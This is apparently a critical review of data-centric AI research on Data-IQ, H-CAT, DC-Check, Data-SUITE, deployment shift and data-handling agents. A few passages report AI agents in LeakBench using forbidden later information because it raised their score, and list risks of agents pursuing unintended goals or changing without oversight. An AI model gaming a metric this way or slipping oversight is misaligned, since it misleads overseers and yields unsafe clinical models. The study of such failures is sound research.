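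Removing Ambiguous patients from the training data could make a model overconfident about new patients who resemble them. Suppose that 60 of 100 patients with the same record die. A good model gives them a 60% risk of death, and all 100 are Ambiguous. If the builders remove them, the model has to extrapolate from patients with clearer outcomes and might predict a 90% risk for similar new patients. Its accuracy on those patients would not change, because it predicts death in both cases and is right for 60 out of 100. But the doctor would see a predicted risk of 90% when the actual risk is 60%.

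An accuracy score cannot detect this kind of damage. To find it, the lab would have had to check whether the predicted risks still matched the actual death rates, and to score the Ambiguous test patients separately. The paper reports neither for this experiment, even though it criticizes average scores. Removing Ambiguous patients could also discard patients from rare groups, since models tend to learn these patients late and late learning raises the Data-IQ score. It is safer to keep Ambiguous patients in the training data and flag predictions for people like them.

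The lab has since made part of this point. In *Dissecting Sample Hardness*, Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar (2024) distinguish outliers from rare but valid examples. They write that outliers are probably errors and that builders may want to filter them out, but that builders should not necessarily discard the rare examples and may need to collect more of them.

### The H-CAT benchmark

That paper introduced H-CAT, a benchmark for methods that score how difficult training examples are. It began by objecting that researchers often supported such methods with a few flagged examples, or by showing that a model improved after they removed the flagged ones, without measuring whether the method had found the right examples. The objection applies to Data-IQ, which the 2024 paper lists as having had only qualitative checks.

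H-CAT measures detection directly. The researchers take a clean dataset, spoil a known share of the examples, and check whether each method's scores identify the spoiled ones. They may change labels at random or in ways that people would, such as calling a handwritten 1 a 7. They may also add noise, insert unrelated pictures, or shift an image so that part of it is cut off. They tested 13 methods on 8 kinds of difficulty, in more than 14,000 combinations of method, difficulty, dataset, model and random seed.

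Methods that follow a model's confidence during training did best overall and were among the most consistent from run to run. They include Data-IQ, Data Maps and AUM, which tracks the margin between the true label and the highest-scoring other label. All the methods got worse as the share of spoiled examples grew, and Seedat and colleagues advise using them only when that share is low.

In the lab's own larger and more careful test, methods of the same class, including Data-IQ and Data Maps, did not differ significantly from each other. This doesn't prove that the two are equally good, but the test did not show the clear advantage over Data Maps that the 2022 paper claimed for Data-IQ.

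In fairness to Data-IQ, most of the tests used images of digits and everyday objects, with only two tabular datasets in an appendix. None of them covered the problem the lab designed Data-IQ for, in which similar patients have different outcomes and every label is correct. The 2022 experiments are still the main evidence on that problem.

H-CAT also can't identify which kind of difficulty a dataset contains, and neither can the methods it tests. This matters most for the Hard group. When Seedat and colleagues applied Data-IQ to film reviews and celebrity photographs in 2022, the Hard examples included glowing reviews labelled negative and photographs with plainly wrong labels. In the medical data, Hard patients were mostly people with surprising outcomes. A person has to look at the record to tell a wrong label from a surprising outcome, such as an unexpected death, which shouldn't be removed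 as an error.

### Newer work on tabular data

Recent work by other groups uses information that Data-IQ leaves out of its sorting rule. Lavi, Shapira and Rappoport (2026), in *Trajectory-Based Difficulty Scoring for Reliable Learning on Tabular Data*, record a boosted model's prediction for each example after every tree. They summarise this path by its variance, largest swing, number of sign changes and stability at the end, among other things. They then train a separate model on held-out examples to learn which kinds of path lead to large errors. On classification tasks, the resulting score ranked examples by error better than established measures of difficulty and uncertainty.

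This partly vindicates Data Maps, since fluctuation is informative about error. It also suggests why the lab found variance so misleading in short runs. A path that climbs steadily to the right answer can have the same variance as one that keeps changing direction, but counting the changes of direction distinguishes them.

Another practical advantage of the approach is that it can score a new patient without knowing the outcome. But it struggles with randomly mislabelled data, as Lavi and colleagues note, and Data-IQ has the same weakness. If the correctly labelled neighbours of a mislabelled example guide the model to the right answer, the example's path may look normal. The same should hold for a patient who died unexpectedly.

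A study from HSE University and the technology company Yandex is relevant to the advice to seek better features. In *Unveiling the Role of Data Uncertainty in Tabular Deep Learning*, Kartashev, Rubachev and Babenko (2025) examined where newer neural networks for tabular data gain their advantage over a simple network. They estimated the data uncertainty of each test example and compared the networks' errors. The newer networks' advantage was disproportionately large where uncertainty was high. The pattern also held on artificial data for which the researchers knew the true uncertainty.

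This is possible even though aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible, because noisy outcomes also make it harder to learn the average outcome for each type of patient, and some models learn it better than others. A better model still can't tell apart two patients with the same record, but it can give them both a more accurate risk estimate. High uncertainty in a group is therefore no reason to stop working on the model. However, the study covered numerical outcomes such as house prices, and the effect may be weaker for outcomes such as death or survival.

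One of its experiments allows a rough comparison of how much features and models affect accuracy. Kartashev and colleagues took a standard set of small photographs, each with 3,072 features, and kept only 50 features chosen at random. A simple network's accuracy fell from 58.3% to 47.5%. Two newer designs, which had been slightly worse than the simple network on the full images, reached 48.7% and 48.5% on the reduced ones. Removing features lowered the simple network's accuracy by about eleven percentage points, and switching to a better single model recovered about one. That favours the lab's advice, but the experiment removed 98% of the features, far more than a hospital loses when it lacks one blood test, and trying another model is usually cheaper than ordering the test for everyone.

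## DC-Check, deployment and AI agents

Data-IQ helps with only one of the thirteen questions in DC-Check, the one about data quality. The full list follows a system from collection to use:

- **Data:** (1) How did you select or collect the data? (2) How did you clean them? (3) Have you assessed their quality? (4) Have you considered synthetic data?
- **Training:** (5) Have you compared different models and settings? (6) Do the training data match the intended use? (7) Do any groups in the data matter in their own right? (8) Are the features or labels noisy?
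- **Testing:** (9) How did you split the data for training and validation? (10) Which metrics and stress tests did you use?
- **Deployment:** (11) Are you monitoring the model? (12) Can you respond when the data shift? (13) Have you given users the means to judge when to trust it?

Seedat and colleagues contrast this list with two earlier kinds of document. Datasheets for Datasets describe a dataset, while Model Cards report a model's training data, performance and limitations. Each covers one part of a system, and teams write it after that part exists. DC-Check covers the whole system, and teams are meant to answer its questions before building anything. If a team realises early that outcomes will arrive a year late, it can plan for the delay instead of only warning users about it in a Model Card.

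### A fire-risk system in Pittsburgh

One of the two case studies in *DC-Check* is a system by Singh Walia and colleagues (2018) that scores properties in Pittsburgh for fire risk. Its data include the fire bureau's incident records from 2009 to 2017, county property assessments and the city's inspection records.

Some of the answers describe careful work. The builders compared several types of model and chose XGBoost for commercial properties and a random forest, another tree-based method, for homes. They split the data by date, with six years for training, one for validation and the last for testing, so the models trained only on data from before the test period. They also prioritized catching fires over avoiding false alarms, because an unnecessary inspection does less harm than a missed fire.

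Other answers are weaker. Nobody had assessed data quality because the builders relied on government sources to do their own checks, and they gave much the same reason in their answer on noisy labels. Data-centric AI is supposed to challenge this kind of assumption. The builders identified property types as groups of interest but trained the models for average performance. They expected no distribution shift because the city stays the same and the data are always recent. They did not monitor the models because they were retrained every Saturday, and the system did not estimate its own uncertainty.

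A reader can find the system's weak points in a few minutes, which is useful. But DC-Check has no pass mark, so a team can answer "we did not check" and still complete it. The other case study, on screening for diabetic retinopathy, also describes a system that other people had already built. Neither case study shows what happens when a team uses the checklist for planning, its stated purpose.

### Monitoring, retraining and withheld predictions

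The deployment questions start from three kinds of distribution shift. If X stands for the features and Y for the outcome, they are:

- **Covariate shift:** P(X) changes but P(Y | X) does not. The poorer images that Google Health's eye-screening system met in clinics are an example.
- **Label shift:** P(Y) changes but P(X | Y) does not. A disease becomes more common, but the people who have it look the same in the data as before.
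- **Concept drift:** P(Y | X) changes but P(X) does not. During the Covid-19 pandemic, customers with the same records began to spend differently.

For label shift, Seedat and colleagues use the example of an animal classifier trained in North America and used in Africa. That is a bigger problem than label shift, because the model would have no label for many African animals. A clearer example is a disease whose prevalence rises from 10% to 30%. Each patient's odds of disease rise by a factor of (0.3/0.7) / (0.1/0.9), or about 3.9, so a patient whose risk the model puts at 20% now has a risk of about 49%. The model still ranks patients as well as before, so its AUC would not change, even though its risk estimates are much too low.

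The most direct way to monitor a model is to compare its accuracy in use with its expected accuracy. But if the model predicts death within a year, a hospital must wait up to a year to score each prediction. In the meantime, it can check that incoming records obey simple rules, such as no negative ages, and compare recent features and predictions with those from training. It has to choose how many weeks of data to compare at a time, because a short window produces false alarms from chance variation and a long one delays real alarms. If hundreds of features trigger an alarm at once, staff may not know which to investigate first.

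These substitutes cannot detect pure concept drift. The distribution of the features stays the same, so the distribution of a fixed model's predictions does too, and no alarm goes off as the predictions become less accurate. Detecting the decline requires data on outcomes. A hospital could also track an outcome that is known sooner, such as death within 30 days, although that may not drift in the same way.

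The right response depends on the kind of shift. Builders need recent data after concept drift, because a model trained on older outcomes learns a relation that no longer holds. After covariate shift, the old records are still correct, and builders can add examples of the new inputs, perhaps synthetic ones. Seedat and colleagues leave open how often to retrain. Their table of suggested software lists "Tools needed" for updating a dataset in response to failures.

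Late outcomes also limit retraining, since a one-year mortality model can learn only from patients whose outcome is already known. Weekly retraining does not replace monitoring, as the Pittsburgh answers suggest. If one of the city's databases starts to supply wrong values, the retrained model will learn from them.

The last question covers selective prediction, which means withholding uncertain predictions and referring those cases to a person. The lab's own test on Ambiguous patients showed that the uncertainty estimates it relies on can be misleading. Referral also creates extra work. According to the second case study, the retinopathy system rejects slightly blurred images even when it could have made a strong prediction, and someone then has to examine those patients.

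### Data-SUITE

Some records are unusual even though each value in them is ordinary. Many adults are 1.90 m tall and many weigh 50 kg, but few are both. Seedat, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Data-SUITE*, describe a way to flag such records without a model of the outcome:

1. Enlarge the training set with synthetic records from a copula, a statistical model of how the features vary together.
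2. Compress each record into a few numbers that capture the main patterns.
3. For each feature, train a small model to predict its value from the compressed record.
4. Measure the errors of these predictions on records set aside for calibration, and use them to put an interval around each predicted value in a new record.

The last step is conformal prediction. In its simplest form, with 99 calibration records and a target of 90% coverage, the margin is the 90th smallest error. If that margin is 12 kg and the predicted weight is 85 kg, the interval runs from 73 to 97 kg. A recorded weight of 50 kg falls outside it, so Data-SUITE labels the value inconsistent. The full method also adjusts the interval's width for each record, and a wide interval marks a value as uncertain.

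Unlike Data-IQ, Data-SUITE doesn't need outcome labels, so a hospital could use it on the day a patient arrives. In the lab's tests on data from different medical sites, biased data and data with concept drift, Data-SUITE was the best method for finding records on which a prediction model would be reliable. But it can only help with drift that also shows up in the features.

A flag needs careful reading. With 90% intervals, about one ordinary value in ten falls outside, so a normal record with 30 features will have about three inconsistent values. The coverage guarantee also assumes that new records resemble the calibration records. Those can include synthetic records, so the guarantee depends on how accurate the copula is. Data-SUITE has no model of the outcome, so it can't show whether an odd weight matters for the prediction.

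### Does the checklist improve reliability?

Seedat and colleagues describe the DC-Check questions as "by no means prescriptive, complete, or exhaustive". They report no trial that compares teams with and without DC-Check, and name no outside organisation that uses it. On its *DC-Check Resources* page, the van der Schaar Lab asks users of the checklist to get in touch, but lists none. The case for DC-Check therefore rests on the argument that each question addresses a known way for systems to fail. I find this a plausible reason to ask the questions, but it is little evidence on whether teams that ask them build better systems.

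A trial of the checklist would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could give several teams the same dataset with planted faults, give half of the teams the checklist, and count the faults each team finds and the hours it takes.

The case studies give some reason for doubt. Both give the same answer about failures, that "the dataset is updated weekly". This makes sense for Pittsburgh, but the retinopathy system has no retraining pipeline or automated monitoring, according to other answers in the same case study. The sentence looks like a copying error, and if the checklist's creators can make one in a published example, a busy team filling in the checklist can too.

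The list also has a serious gap, because none of its thirteen questions covers whether each feature will be available at the time of prediction. A model that predicts at admission whether a patient will die must not use the length of the hospital stay, which isn't known yet. Using such a feature is called leakage, and AI agents are prone to it.

### Agents that manage their own data

An AI agent, in this context, is a language model that can run code, query databases and browse the web to complete a task in many steps. In *What's the next frontier for Data-centric AI?* (2025), Seedat, Liu and van der Schaar argue that developers should give agents four abilities:

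- **Acquiring data:** finding sources, extracting records, and asking experts or running experiments when the data do not exist yet.
- **Processing data:** working out why data are faulty before repairing them.
- **Creating test data:** generating new cases, including simulated conversations, to test AI systems.
- **Adapting:** noticing that the world has changed and updating data and knowledge without forgetting what still holds.

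Their best example, which concerns data processing, is an agent that fills in missing blood pressure readings with the population average, without accounting for the fact that whether a reading is missing depends on how ill the patient is. The resulting model underestimates the risk of death. The code runs without error, so an agent that judges its work only by whether the code runs would not detect the problem.

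This is a position paper with no working system or experiments, but it answers two objections. The first is that agents will handle data well once they reason well enough. Seedat and colleagues reply that reasoning cannot make up for missing or unreliable data, and that even advanced models still make things up. The second is that agents already struggle with simpler work. *DSAgentBench* (2026) gives this some support, since even the strongest agents rarely completed data-science projects from acquisition to modelling, although part of the difficulty was operating a desktop computer. Seedat and colleagues respond by proposing to start in narrow fields such as scientific research and improve reasoning and data handling together.

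### Will better reasoning be enough?

Evidence from 2026 partly supports the first objection. In *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?*, Ma, Shankar and colleagues built a benchmark of 104 questions on 17 datasets, with records spread over several databases and mismatched identifiers. The best agent scored 57% on first attempts. About 90% of wrong answers came from a faulty plan or faulty code, and only 11% from choosing the wrong data (one answer could have more than one fault). Removing the descriptions of the databases and the hints about their faults changed average accuracy by at most five percentage points.

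Results then improved rapidly with better models. In *What Happens When the Model Eats the Stack?*, Patel, Jha and colleagues (2026) ran a general coding agent on the same benchmark with successive OpenAI models. Accuracy rose by more than 35 points from o3 (early 2025) to GPT-5.6 Sol (mid-2026), with no engineering specific to the data. With the newest model, the general agent also beat a specialised data agent.

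The remaining failures look more like the problem the lab describes. Over 60% of the newest agent's failures came from misunderstanding the task or the data, such as using the wrong table or matching the wrong identifiers. Ma and colleagues would count some of these misunderstandings as faulty plans, so this result conflicts with the 90% figure less than it seems to. Both teams relied on language models to classify the failures. When one of Ma's co-authors checked 30 cases, 20 matched the model's labels exactly.

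Patel and colleagues then let the agent study the databases and 12 sample questions and write notes for later use. One set of notes took under three minutes, cost about a dollar, and raised accuracy on new questions by 19 points. Knowledge of the data mattered, but the agent acquired it by itself. More information did not always help. A much longer set of notes, on the structure of the databases, slightly lowered accuracy.

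An agent can also have the right information and ignore it. *AgentCheck* (2026) asked five agents for India's current population, and three gave a planted figure from the 2011 census. The data included the year, which the other two agents read. All five did worst on this type of fault, in which data are out of date, contradictory, irrelevant or empty but produce no error message. Similarly, on one of Ma and colleagues' datasets, agents never discovered that identifiers were corrupted unless a hint told them. More careful reasoning might fix both problems.

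Even the blood pressure example is less clear-cut than it was. *Joint Treatment Effect Estimation from Incomplete Healthcare Data* (2026) compared ways of filling in medical measurements that were missing for reasons related to their values. A method built on GPT-5.4 ranked best overall, and its average error rose only from 1.91 to 2.06 as the missing share went from 30% to 80%. A language model seems able to use learned relationships between measurements. But the filled-in values are still estimates, and they may be least accurate for the unusual patients whose readings doctors most need.

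The authors' reply is therefore right about facts that nobody recorded, since reasoning can't reveal the result of a genetic test that was never done. But much of what agents lack is already in the data, and better general models are learning to find it. The four abilities may be as important as the lab believes and still not need the separate research programme it proposes.

### Checklists for agents

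Seedat and colleagues criticize agents for treating data processing as a "procedural checklist" instead of reasoning about context. The criticism is awkward because their lab published DC-Check, which is itself a checklist. The lab could answer that DC-Check is meant to make people think, but the Pittsburgh answers show that people can also fill it in without much thought.

Written rules can help agents a great deal. For *LeakBench* (2026), Bao, Jiang and colleagues had agents build models that predict death in hospital, using data that included information recorded after the time of prediction. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek Flash each used this later information in all 10 runs. When told to use only what is known at admission, neither used it in any of 10 runs. Two older models still broke the rule in 9 and 4 of 10 runs, but an automatic check that sent their work back for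 correction eliminated the violations in both. A procedure works well for a rule with no exceptions, but reasoning about context is more useful where the right choice varies, as with missing values.

The best way to select training data seems to depend on the model. In *CALIMEM*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 12 standard selection recipes on 55 combinations of biological dataset and model. On one dataset, the recipe that ranked first for one model ranked eleventh for another. Agents that tried a selection, trained the model and revised their choice did better than the fixed recipes, but they also overgeneralized. After one method of rebalancing the data failed once, an agent concluded that rebalancing does not help and stopped trying it. Results improved when the agents had to predict each outcome and revise their beliefs when a prediction was wrong.

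### How much should people be involved?

Seedat and colleagues imagine agents that find their own weaknesses and improve, "all without direct human involvement". Data-IQ, which shares two authors with the agents paper, calls for experts to check the method's output. The agents paper is inconsistent on this point, since it also calls for agents that consult experts. A trader, for instance, can tell an agent not to delete data from a sudden market crash as an error, because the crash was real.

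*CALIMEM* shows that agents can improve without a person in the loop when researchers supply a fixed and valid score. *LeakBench* shows the danger of a score that omits something important. Its agents chose forbidden information because it raised the score. Somebody who knows when hospital staff record each item has to set the rule for which information is forbidden.

An appendix to the agents paper lists five risks and a brief remedy for each:

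| Risk | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|
| Agents pursue goals that people did not intend, or change without oversight | Limits on what agents may do, and human involvement |
| Agents choose sources that reinforce a bias | Human guidance on starting assumptions and sources |
| Agents act outside their field, such as a biomedical agent reading legal documents | Limits on permitted sources, and sometimes a closed setting |
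| Agents break privacy rules when collecting data | Compliance with the law, and removal or anonymisation of sensitive data |
| Attackers plant false or harmful data | Detection of unusual data, and records of where data came from |

The first two remedies bring back the people whom the vision of self-improvement leaves out. The last is harder than it sounds, because a check for unusual data may also reject data from a real market crash.

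The lab had already built a more cautious version, CliMB-DC, an assistant for clinicians and other experts who do not write code. *Towards Human-Guided, Data-Centric LLM Co-Pilots* (Saveliev, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how one agent plans the work and revises the plan, another carries out each step, and the expert guides both in ordinary language. The researchers say that tools for repairing data are "not a panacea", because filling in a value or correcting a label without knowing the context can destroy important information.

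Saveliev and colleagues list twelve common data problems, including leakage. In one example, an existing assistant kept "Alive Status" as a feature in a model meant to predict "Event Status", which made the model's excellent score meaningless. A clinician without machine learning training can spot this mistake if the assistant shows which columns it plans to use. They report that CliMB-DC handled such problems much better than existing assistants on real healthcare datasets.
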